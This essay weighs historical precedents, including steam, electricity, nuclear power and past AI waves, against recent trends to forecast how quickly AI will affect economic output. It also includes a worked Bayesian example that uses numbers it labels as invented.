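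### Forecasting from similar cases

The psychologist Daniel Kahneman learned the difference while helping to write a school curriculum in Israel in the 1970s. His team expected to finish in about two years but took eight. After they made that estimate, Kahneman asked a colleague, an expert on curricula, how similar teams had done. The colleague had just given the same estimate as everyone else, but he recalled that about 40% of those teams had never finished and that the rest had taken seven to ten years.

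The planning researcher Bent Flyvbjerg turned this into a procedure for large building projects. The forecaster collects comparable projects, works out how far their results differed from their forecasts, and adjusts the new forecast by that much. In 2005, Flyvbjerg and two colleagues reported on 27 rail projects whose planners had, on average, expected about twice as many passengers as turned up. A planner who expects ten million passengers on a new line would therefore start from about five million. According to *From Nobel Prize to project management*, the American Planning Association has encouraged planners to use the method alongside their usual ones, especially for non-routine projects.

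The method works much less well for technological revolutions, because there are so few of them. Steam took 138 years from its first commercial product to have a measurable effect on output, electricity took 38 and computers took 44. If AI's time came from the same pool, AI would be equally likely to rank first, second, third or fourth in speed, so it would have a 50% chance of falling outside the range of the other three. With 27 past cases, that chance would be only 7%.

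The three cases are also on the list because they succeeded. Suppose Kahneman's colleague had remembered only the teams that finished. He would have said seven to ten years, which was right, but he would have missed a 40% chance of getting no curriculum at all. Steam, electricity and computers can similarly tell us something about how long a successful revolution takes, but nothing about how often an expected revolution succeeds. (Lists of milestones have a similar bias, since people draw them up afterwards.)

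### Revolutions that stalled

Experts have confidently forecast several revolutions that stopped early or never came.

| Technology | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Civil nuclear power | About 1,000 American reactors by 2000 (US Atomic Energy Commission, early 1970s) | Just over 100, supplying a fifth of the country's electricity |
| Supersonic airliners | A market for 500 by 1990 (US Federal Aviation Administration, 1967) | 14 Concordes in airline service, the last of which retired in 2003 |
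| The first wave of AI | Machines able to do any work a man can do by 1985 (Herbert Simon, 1965) | Governments cut funding in the 1970s |
| The second wave of AI | Computers that reason and converse, within about ten years (Japan's Fifth Generation project, 1982) | The project ended in the early 1990s with little commercial use |

The nuclear forecast came largely from extending a trend. American electricity use had been growing by about 7% a year, doubling every decade, and utilities were ordering dozens of reactors. Then the oil crisis of 1973 slowed the growth in demand, while reactors became slower and more expensive to build. Orders had almost stopped before the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979. France relied on the same physics but had one state-owned utility and a few standard designs, and nuclear power's share of its electricity rose from less than a tenth in the early 1970s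 to about three-quarters by 1990. Nuclear weapons were the largest jump in AI Impacts' study. A great technical advance can therefore change one field at once but stall in another, and its progress can also differ between countries.

Concorde crossed the Atlantic in about three and a half hours, as its engineers had promised. But it burned far more fuel per passenger than an ordinary jet, and its sonic boom led the United States to ban civil supersonic flight over land in 1973. Airlines found that most passengers preferred lower fares to faster flights, and airliners today fly no faster than those of the 1960s.

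The early waves of AI are harder to classify. In 1958 Simon and his colleague Allen Newell predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. It took 39, until IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997. In the 1980s, companies bought expert systems, programs that applied hundreds or thousands of rules taken from human specialists. Some saved their owners a lot of money, but they were expensive to keep up to date and failed on cases their rules didn't cover. We could count each wave as a revolution that failed, or both as early parts of a single revolution under way since the 1950s. On the second reading, AI has taken a very long time to develop, and its history gives us more reason to doubt forecasts of dates than to doubt the technology.

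Four failures and three successes don't give a failure rate, since people remember famous disappointments as selectively as famous successes. A proper reference class would list everything that well-informed people called revolutionary at the stage AI has now reached, before anyone knew the outcome. AI has already spread far more widely than supersonic travel or expert systems ever did, with 45% of American workers using it. Civil nuclear power is the more relevant precedent. It supplied about 17% of the world's electricity in the 1990s before its share fell to about 9%. AI could similarly level off at a low ceiling after a fast start, and early adoption data can't rule this out.

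### How the choice of case sets the answer

When asked how to choose a reference class, Kahneman advised trying several, according to a quotation in Conversable Economist's *Reference Class Forecasting* (2023). If the resulting forecasts agree, they are probably about right, and if they don't, the forecaster needs to think more. Arguments over which class to use are common and have been nicknamed "reference class tennis". Kris Yotam's wiki's *Reference class forecasting* gives the example of forecasting how long a psychology textbook will take, using all books, all textbooks or only psychology textbooks. A narrower class is more similar to the case but contains fewer examples.

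The economist Paul Krugman brings this problem to AI. Krugman (2026), in *AI and the Pitfalls of Innovation*, observes that commentators such as Azeem Azhar and John Burn-Murdoch have relied heavily on electrification. He thinks it a good choice but wants to give two other episodes equal weight:

- Electrification was a radical invention with a long delay. If AI takes as long as electricity did, counting from ChatGPT, its effect on output will become clear in about 2060.
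- The productivity boom after the Second World War came, in Krugman's view, without radical new technologies. The best growth of the next few decades might therefore have little to do with AI.
- The boom from information technology came late and ended after about ten years. On the computer's timetable, AI's would begin in about 2066 and be over by the late 2070s.

Electricity and computers took similarly long to raise productivity growth, but the gains lasted for different lengths of time. The similar delays are weaker evidence than they look, because economists first compared computers with electricity when they were looking for an earlier technology whose benefits had also come late. The post-war boom can't be used to estimate a delay, but it does show that a rise in productivity growth would not by itself prove that AI had caused it.

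Other writers reach different conclusions because they ask different questions. Kishtainy (2025), in *A New Industrial Revolution?*, compares AI with steam, electricity and information technology and expects its full economic effect to take time, depending on organisation and policy. Makrehchi compares AI with nuclear technology for its global and irreversible risks, with the Industrial Revolution for its effect on work, and with fifty years of computing for continuity. Using several comparisons is better than seeking a single best analogy, since a technology can resemble steam in one way and nuclear technology in another. But a forecaster using this method has no rule for what to do when two of the comparisons imply different dates.

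Brianna Rosen, who directs the Oxford Programme for Cyber Technology Policy, argues that past technological revolutions are poor guides to AI's speed and scale. Cybernews' *We think we've seen tech revolutions before* describes how relying on them creates a false sense of security, in which people feel they already know how to handle another big change. Rosen's main worry is that experts don't agree on whether anyone can make AI systems reliably follow human intentions. She also fears that AI errors in intelligence or military work could start a conflict. Past revolutions are reassuring partly because societies had decades to correct their mistakes, but an AI error that started a conflict might leave no time to correct it.

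There is a good case against taking comfort from the precedents, but it doesn't establish that AI will be faster. If past revolutions are poor guides, they support a forecast of sudden upheaval no better than a forecast of slow upheaval, so a forecast should allow for a wider range of dates, both earlier and later. How reassuring the precedents are also depends on which ones people choose. A list that includes nuclear weapons, as Makrehchi's does, is much less reassuring.

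### What is different this time

It is more useful to ask what caused the delay in each earlier case and whether AI has the same problem. AI runs mostly on existing networks and devices, so it avoids the long wait for new buildings that delayed electricity's adoption, but firms still have to reorganise their work.

Software is also easy to copy. Training a second radiologist takes about a decade, but a company that wants a second copy of a trained model needs only more chips to run it on. (Copies also share their faults, so one serious error could make thousands of customers stop using a system on the same day.)

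The largest difference is that AI can work on its own improvement. Engineers used steam engines and electric motors to build better ones, but the machines did not design them. METR attributes most of the recent speed-up at Anthropic to AI and saw signs that fully autonomous contributions would soon play a larger role, The Indian Express reports. Infobae notes that METR's estimate that progress has roughly doubled could be too low for the coming months if Anthropic automates more of its research.

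Reliability is one of several other differences that could make AI slower, because small chances of error add up over a long job. If a job has 20 steps and an AI gets each one right 98% of the time, it finishes the whole job without an error only 67% of the time. To reach 98% for the whole job, it needs 99.9% on each step, which means making one-twentieth as many mistakes. An AI's mistake can also look exactly like good work, so someone has to be paid to check, whereas it was obvious when an electric motor failed to turn a machine.

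Regulation is another obstacle, because hospitals, banks and courts need licensed people to approve many decisions, and lawmakers would have to change the rules that require this before AI could replace those people. Physical supply is also a limit. Developers can release a new model to millions of people in a day, but a chip factory takes several years to build and a major power line can take ten. To do a large share of the world's work, AI would need far more chip factories and power lines than it has now.

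Governments or companies could also slow AI on purpose. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for companies to improve their models more slowly, as KSL reports in *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. According to The Indian Express, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported him, while Nvidia's Jensen Huang and President Donald Trump disagreed.

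Most differences that favour speed shorten development time or spread time, and most obstacles lengthen the time to effect. Self-improvement is the exception, since much more capable AI might also help firms reorganise. People who expect a fast revolution and people who expect a slow one disagree mainly about how much it would help.

### A worked example with invented numbers

Bayes' rule gives a way to combine precedent with new evidence. The forecaster starts with the odds of a claim, then multiplies them by a likelihood ratio, which is how probable the new evidence is if the claim is true, divided by how probable it is if the claim is false. Odds convert to a probability by

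probability = odds / (1 + odds)

The claim that AI will be faster than any earlier revolution means here that it will measurably affect national output sooner after its first usable product than steam, electricity or computers did. Based on these three precedents, AI has a one in four chance of being the fastest, so the starting odds are 1 to 3. All the other numbers here are invented to show how the method works.

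Quick uptake by consumers is weak evidence for the claim. A free chatbot on phones that people already own would probably spread fast even if it took fifty years to affect the economy. Suppose the chance of quick uptake is 90% if the claim is true and 75% if it is false, a ratio of 1.2. Multiplying prior odds of 1 to 3 by 1.2 gives 0.4 to 1, so the probability of the claim rises from 25% to about 29%.

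A sustained rise in national productivity growth within ten years would be much stronger evidence. Suppose such a rise has a 50% chance if the claim is true and a 10% chance if it is false, since a boom could have other causes, as the post-war one did. If the rise happens, the ratio is 5 and the claim's probability rises to about 63%. If it doesn't, the ratio is 50% divided by 90%, or 0.56, and the probability falls to 16%.

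The starting odds matter as much as the evidence. Giving AI a one-in-four chance of being the fastest assumes that it will be a successful revolution. If half of all expected revolutions stall, that chance falls to one in eight.

| New evidence | Ratio | Starting from 25% | Starting from 12.5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quick consumer uptake | 1.2 | 29% | 15% |
| Sustained rise in productivity growth | 5 | 63% | 42% |
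| No such rise within ten years | 0.56 | 16% | 7% |

Counting the same evidence repeatedly is an easy mistake. Most reports of fast uptake describe one fact, that a lot of people have tried AI, so ten of them together justify multiplying the odds by only slightly more than 1.2. Someone who multiplies by 1.2 for each report will reach a probability of 67%, which is higher than the rise in productivity would justify.

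METR's finding about Anthropic is harder to score because people who accept all of its measurements can still disagree about what they imply. Someone who thinks slow organisations will limit the pace of change, whatever AI can do, should give it a ratio close to 1. Someone who expects better AI to do the reorganising might give it a 3, which would raise the probability from 25% to 50%.

### Forecasts from trends and from precedent

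The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, relies mainly on trends in AI itself. On 10 November 2026, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, forecast that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027, assuming nobody deliberately slows development by much. By this they mean, roughly, AI that a company would choose over the world's best human researchers if it could have only one or the other. They also gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028.

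The group reached these dates in several ways. Extending the recent trend in "research taste", the ability to choose promising experiments, gave July or September 2027. Extending staff's own estimates of how much AI speeds up their work gave mid-2028, and extending Anthropic's figures for how much of its research it has automated gave late 2027. They also inferred from METR's report that AI was progressing at 1.7 times its historical rate. Among the simulated futures in their existing computer model that matched this figure in November 2026, the median date was February 2027.

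These routes are less independent than they look, because most of them depend on data about one company, and METR's report influenced the forecast more than anything else did. Three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of the model had given less than a 4% chance to a speed-up of 1.7 times or more by November. This miss is a reason to expect faster progress, but also to trust the model less, including its new date. Lifland and colleagues looked for the cause of the error but couldn't reach a firm conclusion.

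Several of the group's forecasters moved their AGI dates later as 2025 went on, then earlier in 2026, as *A visualization of changing AGI timelines* describes. In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo brought forward his date for AI that could replace a company's programmers from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead admitted in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) that nobody knows what METR time horizon would correspond to that ability, or whether any finite one would. Revising a forecast on new evidence is good practice, but shifts of a year or more within months show that a trend of this kind does little to constrain the date.

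Some people who accept the trend draw a milder conclusion from it. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi gives a somewhat under 50% chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027. He says that if there is no slowdown, he would be surprised, but not shocked, if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. He worries that others are treating 2027 as the expected date when it is only a serious possibility.

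The Forecasting Research Institute surveys a panel of AI experts and superforecasters, who have unusually good records on past questions. It counts a system as AGI only if it is commercially available and outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. In the institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert gives an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that such a system exists.

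| Forecast | Event | Date | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Probably 2027 | No substantial deliberate slowdown |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts, April–May 2026 | AGI, by agreement of most of the panel | Median 2050, with a quarter of the probability by 2039 | It happens before 2100 |
| The same, superforecasters | The same | Median 2047 | The same |

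Part of the gap between 2027 and 2050 comes from the definitions, since a system could replace AI researchers without being able to do every office job. But the AI Futures Project's other milestone, AI that beats top experts at virtually every task, requires at least as much ability as the panel's AGI. The project puts the chance of reaching it before 2028 at 35% to 65%, while the panel's figures imply only about a 20% chance of AGI by 2039 (80% of 25%). The two forecasts therefore disagree about timing, even allowing for the panel's extra requirements about cost and sale.

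The panel also answered six months before METR's report, and its forecasts may have been too cautious even then. The median expert expected AI to reach an 80% time horizon of about 3 hours 24 minutes by the end of 2026, but METR published a figure of 3 hours 6 minutes on 8 May, before the survey closed.

The institute doesn't say how far the panel relied on precedent, but the experts did have to compare AI with earlier technologies in one question. They estimated how much AI will have affected society by 2040, on a scale where electricity is a "technology of the century", agriculture one of the millennium and the rise of humans one of the epoch. On average, they gave these three levels probabilities of 35%, 24% and 11%, which add up to a 70% chance of an effect at least as large as electricity's. The year 2040 is only 18 years after ChatGPT, less than half the time electricity took to raise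 American output. If the experts meant effects on the economy as well as on daily life, they expect AI to have its effect much faster than earlier technologies did, and most of them expect this to happen before AGI exists.
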